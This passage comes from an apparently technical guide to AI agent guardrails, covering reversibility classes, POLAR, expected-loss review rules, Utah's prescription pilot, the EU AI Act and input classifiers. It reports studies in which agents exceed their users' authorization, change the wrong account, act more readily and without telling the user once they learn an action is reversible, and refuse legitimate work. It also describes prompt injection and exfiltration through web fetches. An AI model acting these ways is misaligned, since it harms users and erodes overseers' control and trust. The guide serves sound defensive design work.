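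Waghmare and Sufi compared such labels with their own registry, which classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. They could translate the developers' labels into these classes for 481 of the tools, and the two classifications differed for 118, or about a quarter. The developers' labels were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had labels that amounted to "read-only".

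That comparison does not prove the developers wrong, because the registry is a draft that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

Most of the mismatches were in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings agreed with the registry for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. The registry listed 31 tools as restorable, and Sufi agreed about one of them. The disagreements were often about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. Whether an action meets the requirements for R1 depends on the same questions.

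The review is weak evidence about how many labels are wrong, because Sufi co-wrote the scheme and approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Waghmare and Sufi do not present the match rate as a measure of accuracy. The concentration in the middle is still a useful warning, since designers gain most from an R1 label, which lets the agent act before anyone reviews the action. Someone should test the undo procedure before relying on that label. When Waghmare and Sufi tested some of their own undo procedures on files, databases and browsers, several worked only under particular conditions.

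### What the classes would have stopped

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the calls that would have needed a person's approval. The runs came from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. All of the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, as the agent. Waghmare and Sufi compared the classes with a simple rule that asks for approval before every write and never before a read.

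The tested version also tracked the session. Once the agent had read any data, a call that could send data out counted as R4 unless its destination was on an approved list.

The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 of these successes to a particular call. The system would have asked before making that call in 18 of the 29 runs under the plain rule, and in all 29 under the five classes with session tracking. The whole difference came from web page fetches, which look like reads but can send out private data in the requested address. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetches as ordinary reads, the score for the five classes fell to 18. A plain rule with one extra line about web addresses might therefore have done as well as the five classes.

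Waghmare and Sufi had also expected the classes to reduce the number of approvals in ordinary work, but they found no reduction. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, the classes would have required 1,904 approvals and the plain rule 1,895. In each of the three customer-service settings (an airline, a shop and a telecom company), both rules required the same number of approvals, such as 776 over the 456 shop runs. This is probably because almost everything a customer-service agent changes falls into R2 or above, where both rules require approval.

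A third rule, which required approval only for highly severe actions, cut the approvals to 1,087 but would have caught only nine of the 29 attacks. The replay also did not include a pre-approved budget for R2 actions, the part of the scheme most likely to reduce approvals in a shop. Because the replay used old recordings, it could not show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

### POLAR's search for a way back

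A designer can also have software look for a way to undo each action the agent proposes. The guardrail in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this. A human expert first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes one or more calls, the guardrail works backward from the last one, looking for an inverse sequence, a list of calls that would undo the proposal step by step.

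Every step gets a score between 0 and 1. In the table, *w* is the expert's confidence in the entry, and the loss measures how hard the step is to undo, on a scale from 0 to just under 1.

| How the effect could be reversed | Airline example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | None among the airline's tools | *w* |
| The same tool reverses it while some condition holds | Changing the bags on a booking | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
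| A further call makes up for it at a cost | Changing flights back and paying the fare difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It cannot be, because the call uses something up | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It cannot be, because the effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the proposal if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

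Suppose an airline's agent proposes to add a bag to a booking and then change the flight. POLAR starts with the flight. The expert is 95% confident that the agent can change it back, and has set the loss from the fare difference at 0.10, so this step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Removing the bag scores 0.99. The weaker of the two is 0.855, which is above 0.80, so both calls go ahead. If the loss were 0.20, the flight step would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the proposal. If the agent also wanted to email the customer a certificate, that step would score 0 and so would the whole sequence, however easily the agent could reverse the rest. (Scores of 0.99 and 0.855 both occur among the plans that POLAR approved in tests, but the 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20 are invented for illustration.)

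Using the weakest step's score keeps an irreversible step from being offset by many that are easy to undo. But it also ignores how costs add up. Five flight changes at 0.855 each score the same as one, although undoing them means paying five fare differences. The score also combines doubt with expense, so 0.81 can describe a cheap reversal that the expert is unsure about or an expensive one that is almost certain to work.

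Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six fairly small models in the same three settings, for a total of 18 combinations. Task reward, the benchmark's score for completing the customer's task correctly, improved in only eight combinations: four of six for the airline, three for the telecom company and one for the shop. With gpt-oss-120B in the shop, average reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

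The list of blocked calls suggests why. The most frequent entry was gpt-oss-120B trying to process returns of delivered goods, which POLAR blocked 150 times. The expert's entries treated a return as an effect that leaves the system, so every return scored 0, whether or not the customer was entitled to it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so a block is less likely to prevent one and more likely to stop a correct call, which may be why both of the strongest airline models did worse with POLAR than without it. Kang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because nobody checked which blocked calls were mistakes.

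Even the gains may not come from the search for an inverse. In a separate test with one airline model, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Stopping a weak agent from changing bookings may be enough to improve its results.

POLAR's records are more useful than its vetoes. When POLAR refuses an action, it records which step could not be undone, and a designer can check and correct that finding. An automatic veto on anything hard to reverse would stop the online shop's agent from doing what customers most often need.

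### Reversible, harmless and permitted

The trouble with returns shows that a designer needs to know more about an action than whether it can be undone. The designer also needs to know its severity, meaning how much harm it does, and its authorization, meaning whether the person asking has the right to it. An action can be acceptable on one of these three counts and unacceptable on the others.

When an agent posts a public message and then deletes it, the page looks as it did before, but the people who read the message still know what it said, and some may have acted on it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who responds to an offer before the sender withdraws it. Nothing the agent does later can undo that response. The message is therefore R4 whether it contained a spelling mistake or a customer's home address, and the two cases differ only in severity.

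If a shop charges a customer twice by mistake, it can refund the second charge, which makes the charge R2. But the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime, so a compensable action can do more harm than an irreversible one. The refund can also be a mistake. If the payment service stops responding, the agent may not know whether the second charge went through. If it refunds a charge that never went through, the shop pays out money it never received. Trofimov and Novikov propose a refund tool that checks the original payment before it pays.

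An undo is itself an action with its own effects, and its class can change while other people keep working. For example, an agent edits a shared document, and a colleague then adds a paragraph. If the agent detects an error in its edit and restores the copy it saved at the start, the document matches its earlier state exactly, but the colleague's paragraph is gone.

Whether an action is authorized is also separate from whether it can be undone. A customer who asks a shop to erase an account is usually entitled to that, although the erasure is irreversible. An employee who opens a colleague's confidential file without the right to read it has committed a violation, but the call is R0 because it changes nothing. The premature reads in DeputyBench were violations of this kind.

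The class also assumes that the agent has picked the right target. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the lookup returned that customer first, the models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. This figure excludes the newest models, which were more careful in related tests if there was some sign of a second match.

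Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when agents know that an action is reversible. They gave 13 of the older models a tool for restoring what they had changed. Models that had previously held back because a second record matched the request acted more often. That would be reasonable if they had told the user about the doubt while there was still time to undo the action, but 11 of the 12 models that acted told the user in no more than half of those cases. This was a single test, but it is a reason to keep the reversibility classes in the harness, where software can use them, instead of saying in the system prompt that mistakes are easy to fix.

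### The shop's tools

The table applies the four steps to the invented shop, with the shop as the actor. The refund tool has two rows because it has an argument for where the money goes. Account closure has three rows because the shop has not yet decided which version to offer.

| Call | Effect | What would restore the earlier state | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the returns policy | None | Nothing to restore | R0 |
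| Look up the signed-in customer's order | None | Nothing to restore | R0 |
| File a closure request for staff | A new entry in a staff queue | Delete the entry before anyone acts on it | R1 |
| Refund as store credit | The customer sees and can spend the credit | Cancel what is unspent; the loss cannot exceed the refund | R2 |
| Refund to a card | Money leaves the shop | Ask the customer to return it | R3 |
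| Deactivate an account for a month | The customer loses access | Staff reactivate the account | R3 |
| Close an account and erase its data | The data are gone | Nothing, without a separate backup | R4 |
| Send a reply | The customer reads it | Nothing, though a correction may help | R4 |
| Any tool not on this list | Unknown | Unknown | R4 |

The card refund is rated R3 because R2 requires a further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent, and the shop cannot take money back from a customer's card on its own. The shop can easily afford to lose €80, which is a reason to rate the severity low, but this does not make the refund easier to recover.

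Staff could reverse a deactivation with one click, but it is still R3 because Waghmare and Sufi put every change to a person's access in that class. They acknowledge that R3 combines two different things. A shop could reasonably record how long reactivation takes next to the class.

The three versions of account closure fall into three classes, although the customer makes the same request each time. Zhai and colleagues argue that only changing an agent's tools, not improving its planning, can make it easier to undo what the agent has already done. The shop can make such a change before deployment by choosing which of the three versions to give the agent.

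The reply is the hardest row to set a policy for. The suggested policy for R4 would require a person to authorize every message, so the shop would no longer have an automatic customer-service agent. Neither a reply that gives the wrong opening hours nor one that reveals a stranger's address can be taken back, so the shop has to separate them by how much harm they could do.

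## Deciding which actions may run without a human

To decide which actions may run unattended, the shop has to consider whether an action can be reversed, how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether a reviewer would catch enough mistakes to be worth paying for.

### An expected-loss rule

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate:

- *p* is the chance that a proposed action is wrong.
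- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes through.
- *d* is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

If the agent acts alone, the average loss per action is *pL*. If a person reviews every action, the shop pays *c* each time and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review therefore saves an average of *pdL* − *c* per action, so it is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, *pdL*, is greater than its cost, *c*.

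Suppose that 2% of the agent's proposed actions are wrong, that a reviewer catches 13.6% of the wrong ones, and that each review costs €1 (two minutes of a clerk's time at €30 an hour). The 13.6% comes from a study covered later, in the discussion of approving single actions. The other figures are invented.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Average cost, acting alone | Average cost, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
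| Refund | €40 | €0.80 | €1.69 |
| Permanent account closure | €5,000 | €100.00 | €87.40 |
| Account closure that staff can undo | €50 | €1.00 | €1.86 |

Reviewing the refund costs €1 and prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.136 × €40, or about €0.11. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong refund would save only €0.80 on average. With these figures, review saves more than it costs for refunds above about €368.

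Reviewing a permanent closure costs the same €1 and prevents €13.60 of loss, so it is clearly worth doing. But the reviewer misses more than six in every seven wrong closures, so a shop that relies on approval alone still carries most of the risk, about €86 of expected loss per closure.

If staff can reliably undo a wrong closure for €50, the expected cost of letting the agent act alone falls to €1. Having a perfect reviewer check permanent closures would have the same expected cost, and a realistic reviewer, who misses some errors, would make it much higher. Adding review to the reversible closure would prevent only another 14 cents of loss.

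This assumes somebody always notices the mistake in time. If the shop deactivates accounts for a month before erasing them, a customer who shops once a year may not try to sign in during that month. If staff catch and reverse nine in ten wrong closures, the average cost is 0.02 × (0.9 × €50 + 0.1 × €5,000), or €10.90. The undo would cost less than review even if it worked for only 13% of wrong closures. However, customers who really want to leave would have to wait a month for the shop to erase their data, which the calculation doesn't include.

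Reviewers also block some good actions. Suppose they block 5% of them, and each mistake costs the shop €10 in extra messages and lost goodwill. That adds about €0.49 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold for refunds from €368 to about €548.

The same rule applies when the reviewer is a program. A one-cent check on a €40 refund saves more than it costs if it catches more than 1.25% of wrong refunds, so the shop can afford software checks on many actions that don't justify a clerk's time.

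### Where the estimate can mislead

A new shop does not know *p*, but it can work out how wrong its guess would have to be to change the decision. The two options cost the same when *p* equals *c*/(*dL*). For the €40 refund that is about 18%, nine times the assumed rate. For the permanent closure it is about 0.15%, so review is cheaper unless the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 680 closures. Even a bad guess would be unlikely to change either decision. The €500 refund is much closer because its break-even rate is 1.5%, so a shop that only believes its rate is about 2% should not rely heavily on the result.

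An average error rate also hides differences between cases. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 refunds of €40 are routine, and the agent gets 1% of those wrong. In the other 50, the customer has two similar orders, and the agent picks the wrong one 21% of the time. The overall error rate is 2%, so the rule would let all 1,000 refunds run. But reviewing one of the 50 costs €1 and prevents an average loss of €1.14. The harness can identify these cases by counting the matching orders, and should send them to a person.

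The rate can also change once people learn the policy. A fraudster who discovers that €40 refunds go through without human review can request 200 of them, so the system needs a limit on the total as well as on each refund.

A frequent small loss and a rare ruinous one can have the same expected loss. A 2% chance of losing €5,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €10 million both come to €100. The shop can absorb the first loss many times, but the second would bankrupt it. A company should therefore decide on the largest loss it could survive and give the agent no means of taking any action that might exceed it, however small *p* appears to be. Human approval is a poor substitute for this limit if the reviewer misses 86% of the mistakes.

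The shop's accounts also leave out some of the harm. If the agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, the shop may lose a customer and pay a fine, but the customer is in danger. When PocketOS lost its data, the loss also affected people who had booked rental cars and had never heard of the company. A company can add an estimate of such harm to *L*, but for some harms no figure is defensible, and the people who bear the risk did not agree to it.

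Finally, the rule accounts only for a reviewer's ability to catch errors. A person who makes a decision can also explain it, hear objections and take responsibility for the result. That may be reason enough to involve a person when a customer disputes a refusal or loses access to something important. But the reviewer needs the time and authority to disagree, and a clerk who approves hundreds of closures a day without opening the records is only nominally responsible for them.

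### How often agents exceed their authorization

The expected-loss rule also fails when an action causes no measurable loss but nobody gave permission for it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions, and for each they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions would exceed the authorization. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code does not compile and allows it to consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but first it posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, which nobody authorized it to do.

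Zhang and colleagues expanded the cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The simulated environment does not block the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the task without taking it. The team ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in all. Another model judged the results. A person independently labelled 100 of the runs and agreed with that model's verdicts on authorization in 97 of them.

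The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so completion is not evidence that an agent stayed within its authorization. More reasoning did not help overall, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

The shop should not assume that *p* falls as *L* rises, because agents might not take more care when the stakes are high. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the forbidden action caused direct harm in one version and none in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with the harmful version and 20.8% with the harmless one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

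Reviewing only conversations that look like attacks would not be enough either. In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the environment contained a malicious instruction and in 23.5% when it contained only ordinary pressure. That pressure might come from a file, a saved memory or a message from someone else.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and field, but it does not prove that asking reduced overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal, which a busy person might not do. How often agents asked ranged from 8.3% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the harness should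 force the agent to ask any important question.

Using 19.2% as the shop's *p* would be a mistake, because Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressure, and many of the oversteps would have cost a shop nothing. The figure would be just enough to send the €40 refund to review, since 0.192 × 0.136 × €40 is €1.04. It may also be too low in some respects, because it counts only the forbidden actions listed in advance, and each run had a five-minute limit. A company has to estimate *p* from its own agent's work.

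### Utah's prescription pilot

A pilot programme in Utah was designed to collect that kind of evidence before letting an AI system act alone. The company Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

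The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a fixed list. The system may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

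In its proposal, the company calls routine refills a lower-risk encounter, but the list of drugs includes blood thinners and antidepressants. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, and wrongly refusing one can leave a patient unprotected against a stroke. In the rule's terms, the loss from blocking a good action may be as large as that from allowing a bad one.

Before deciding whether to renew a prescription, the system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label or bottle, and checks a database for a more recent version of the prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. If the information conflicts or the case falls outside the guidelines, it has to refer the patient to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can send it to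 a doctor.

The agreement removes the doctor's prior approval in stages:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

No prescription renewal runs without a human in Phase One. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system must be consistently safe in that phase before the next can begin. Phase Two depends on correcting mistakes after a renewal, which is possible only for a short time. A doctor who finds a mistake soon after the renewal can call the pharmacy or the patient, but can do nothing about pills the patient has already taken.

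Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in Phase One, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The estimate of *p* is therefore 9% if only the first doctor's judgement counts, or 3% if approval from either doctor is enough. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

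Even the higher figure could leave out some errors, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered and might not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently.

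The reviewing doctors also considered 31% of the system's refusals overly cautious, and a Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who need their medicine. But the tuned system would approve cases that the earlier version refused, so somebody would have to measure the agreement rate again.

A small number of patients also leaves the rate of serious harm uncertain. Even if none of the first 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate 250 patients in a row would escape harm about one time in twenty. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the same reasoning lowers that limit to 0.24%. This uncertainty is a good reason to review every decision in Phase Two, as the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare describes that phase as a check of only 10% of cases,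 which would provide much less evidence.

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports of its approvals, refusals and rates of agreement with doctors, and report any harm it learns of. The state can modify or cancel the pilot, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase but sets no pass marks, so officials have to judge when the results are good enough.

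In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the concern about Phase One, but not about later phases.

Responsibility also becomes less clear as the doctors become less involved. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI system authorized, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still take legal action against Doctronic. In Phase Three, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it, and the company would be responsible for a mistake.

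In October 2026, Utah authorized an AI system for a harder task than renewals: issuing initial prescriptions for acne. Doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Requiring full review for the harder task is a sensible precedent for other fields, because a good record on renewals is little evidence of how well a system will handle first prescriptions, where no earlier doctor has chosen the drug.

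### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more general and does not list which actions an AI system may carry out alone. Under Article 14, systems that the Act classifies as high-risk must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both.

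The people in charge must be able to stop the system and to disregard or reverse its output. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the law's purpose, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override. It also calls for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The general duty in Article 14 therefore allows a high-risk system to act without approval for every action, as long as somebody can watch it and intervene. But an agent may act too quickly for anyone to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a supervisor with a stop button would have been too slow. When an action is quick and irreversible, effective oversight has to happen before it runs, through an approval, a delay or a limit on what the agent can reach.

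The Act has no equivalent of Utah's phases. But it requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy, so a company that removes an approval step should check whether its remaining oversight is adequate. The organization using the system must assign suitable people to oversee it and support them, so a provider cannot meet the whole duty by adding an oversight feature to the system.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline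 updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

These rules probably don't cover the shop's agent, because the list concerns uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, not refunds. The requirement is still a useful design test. For each unattended action, the shop can ask who would notice a mistake and whether that person could act in time.

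### Setting the shop's limits

With the invented figures, the shop could let refunds of up to €368 run unattended. A limit of €180 would be more cautious, because it would still be right if the agent made mistakes twice as often as assumed. The other actions need different limits.

| Action | May it run unattended? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search the returns policy | Yes | None needed |
| Look up an order | Yes | Only the signed-in customer's orders |
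| Refund | Yes, up to €180 | A daily total per customer; staff handle larger refunds and cases with several matching orders |
| Deactivate an account | Yes, if the signed-in customer asked for it | A month's wait before erasure, with a notice to the customer |
| Close and erase an account at once | No | The agent has no tool for it and files a request for staff |
| Send a reply | Yes, for ordinary answers | Only policy text and the customer's own records; staff handle the rest |
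| Use any other tool | No | The harness refuses the call |

The agent can send replies without human review, even though they can't be undone, because mistakes usually do little harm. A wrong answer about opening hours might cost the shop €2 in goodwill, so reviewing such replies would save about half a cent each on average. A reply containing someone else's address could do far more harm, so the shop keeps other people's addresses away from the agent instead of relying on a clerk to spot them.

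The shop could introduce unattended refunds the way Utah planned to introduce unattended renewals. Staff would approve the first 250, check the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check a random sample each month. These checks have to be more careful than ordinary approvals. If 2% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch only 13.6% of those, they will record an error rate of about 0.27%, and the shop will conclude that its agent is seven times as reliable as it is. For each sampled refund, a reviewer should read the order, the payment record and the conversation, and decide the correct refund before seeing what the agent did.

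The shop should also decide in advance when it would stop issuing refunds without staff approval. If careful checks put the error rate above 4%, for example, the €180 limit no longer has a margin of safety, and staff should go back to approving refunds until somebody finds the cause. The checks should also restart after a new model, a new tool or a rewritten system prompt, because the earlier error rate was measured on a different system.

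## Checks before the model: requests, documents and tool results

Input checks range from a few lines of ordinary code to ones that need a second model or changes to the company's databases. A designer should run the simplest checks first, because any request they settle can skip the slower ones.

A check that finds a problem can block the request, remove the offending part, pass the material on with a warning, or ask the customer or a member of staff. *AgentTrust*, which screens tool calls, has four verdicts (allow, warn, block and review) and falls back on review when it can't reach its own judging model. The same fallback suits input checks, since it avoids both letting everything through and refusing everything.

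| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and format | Huge pastes, broken files, text where a number belongs | Anything harmful that is short and well formed | Ask for a corrected version |
| Identity and entitlement | Requests for other people's records | A thief using a customer's own login | Ask the person to sign in, or block |
| Personal data | Card numbers and other data with a fixed format | Details without one, such as a diagnosis | Redact |
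| Scope | Requests unrelated to the shop | Refund fraud, which is on topic | Redirect |
| Harmful content | Threats, abuse, requests for dangerous help | Harm outside its categories | Block, or pass to staff if somebody may be in danger |
| Injection | Familiar ways of giving the model orders | New wording, and statements that are merely false | Remove the passage, or warn and restrict the tools |
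| Age and origin | Old copies and unsupported claims | Changes after the lookup | Fetch the record again, or ask |

### Checks that need no model

A length limit protects the shop from customers who paste in very long text. Asking for a shorter message is better than cutting it off at the limit, because the customer may ask for an exchange instead of a refund in the last line. Format rules are most useful on tool results. If the order lookup can return only a date, an amount and a status from a fixed list, nobody can hide an instruction in those fields. The courier's note is the only free text in the record and the agent rarely needs it, so the shop can leave it out by default.

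The harness should identify users by their login session, never by the text it receives. A message that claims to come from the shop's manager therefore gives the sender no extra permissions. Anyone may ask about the returns policy, but only a signed-in customer may ask about an order.

Customers also paste card numbers into chats. Software can recognise a card number by its length and check digit, and mask it before it reaches the model or the logs. OpenAI's *Examples* includes a ready-made program that finds and masks personal data. If the software also masked order numbers, the agent couldn't look up the orders. Masking should finish before other checks start, because NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that if one check changes the text while others are reading it, the result can depend on their timing.

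### Keeping the conversation on its subject

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early tool for scope checks, built at the chip company NVIDIA. The developer writes sample messages and the path that a conversation should follow after each. A language model condenses every new message into a short description of what the user wants, and the toolkit looks for a matching path. If there is none, the model chooses the next step, so these rules guide a conversation without strictly confining it.

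NVIDIA's current software can use a separate model to check whether a request is on topic. In NVIDIA's customer-service example, the model allows a question about the returns policy but blocks a request for a joke about quantum gravity. The instructions also forbid advice on the user's order, so a shop that copied them unchanged might turn away a customer who asks whether to exchange a torn jacket or return it. The example's refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", wouldn't tell that customer what to do next. A reply that lists what the agent can help with would make the mistaken refusal much less harmful.

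### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Most filters for harmful content are classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Meta's Llama Guard, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, released for anyone to use, shows how one works:

1. The developers define the categories. Llama Guard had six, including violence, weapons and self-harm, with guidelines on what counts as unsafe in each.
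2. People label examples. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies.
3. A model learns from the labels. Llama Guard is a small language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the category.
4. Software reads off a score, which is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" as its first word.
5. The operator sets a threshold, and the check acts on anything that scores above it.

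In an invented example, a check scores a question about whether a drain cleaner is poisonous to cats at 0.40 and a threat against a courier at 0.93. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the threat, while 0.3 would block both messages and 0.95 would block neither. To choose a threshold, the shop should score a labelled sample of its own messages, find the point where the false-positive rate becomes acceptable, and see how many of the bad messages the check still catches there.

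The sample has to come from the shop because scores on a developer's own data are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Inan and colleagues used a measure that combines the share of bad cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own test set, but 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's filter scored lower on both, with 0.764 and 0.588.

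Llama Guard's main advance was to take the categories as part of its input, so an operator can change them without retraining the model. When Inan and colleagues gave it OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each, it scored 0.872 on OpenAI's test data, slightly above OpenAI's own filter. They also warned that their training data was in English and that Llama Guard, being a language model, might be vulnerable to prompt injection.

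NeMo Guardrails took a simpler approach to harmful content, using a general-purpose model to vet each message. With checks on both input and output, an application using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and 2% of helpful ones. It blocked 93% of the harmful requests without any checks, so most of the blocking came from the model's training. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

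### Error rates and cost in production

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for this. In the first stage, a probe, which is a very small classifier, scores every conversation from the model's internal activity as the model replies. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the conversation, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses. The probe can produce many false positives because a high score triggers the second check instead of a refusal.

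Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged conversations were presumably harmful, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

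Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the newer design explains only part of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, its refusal rate was just 0.073%. The gain in security is clearer, as testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older one. Nobody knows the false-negative rate in real traffic, since measuring it would require finding the harmful conversations that the system missed.

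The online shop could not copy this design directly, because companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't read its internal activity and need a separate classifier. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that open classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check on a single graphics card. A probe that shared the main model's computation added about 4 milliseconds.

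Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of requests a system receives. The first-generation classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26% from a much harder one. In *Harmful Intent*, the open classifier ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary requests. When the harmless requests sounded dangerous, it caught only 15% to 31% at the same false-alarm rate. A classifier should therefore make more errors for a shop that sells cleaning chemicals than for one that sells jackets.

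### Screening documents and tool results for injection

Filters for harmful content are poor at catching injections, because an injected instruction, such as one to send a refund to another card, may contain nothing violent or abusive. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared seven detectors. Two designed for broader safety purposes, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, caught only 37% and 42% of injections.

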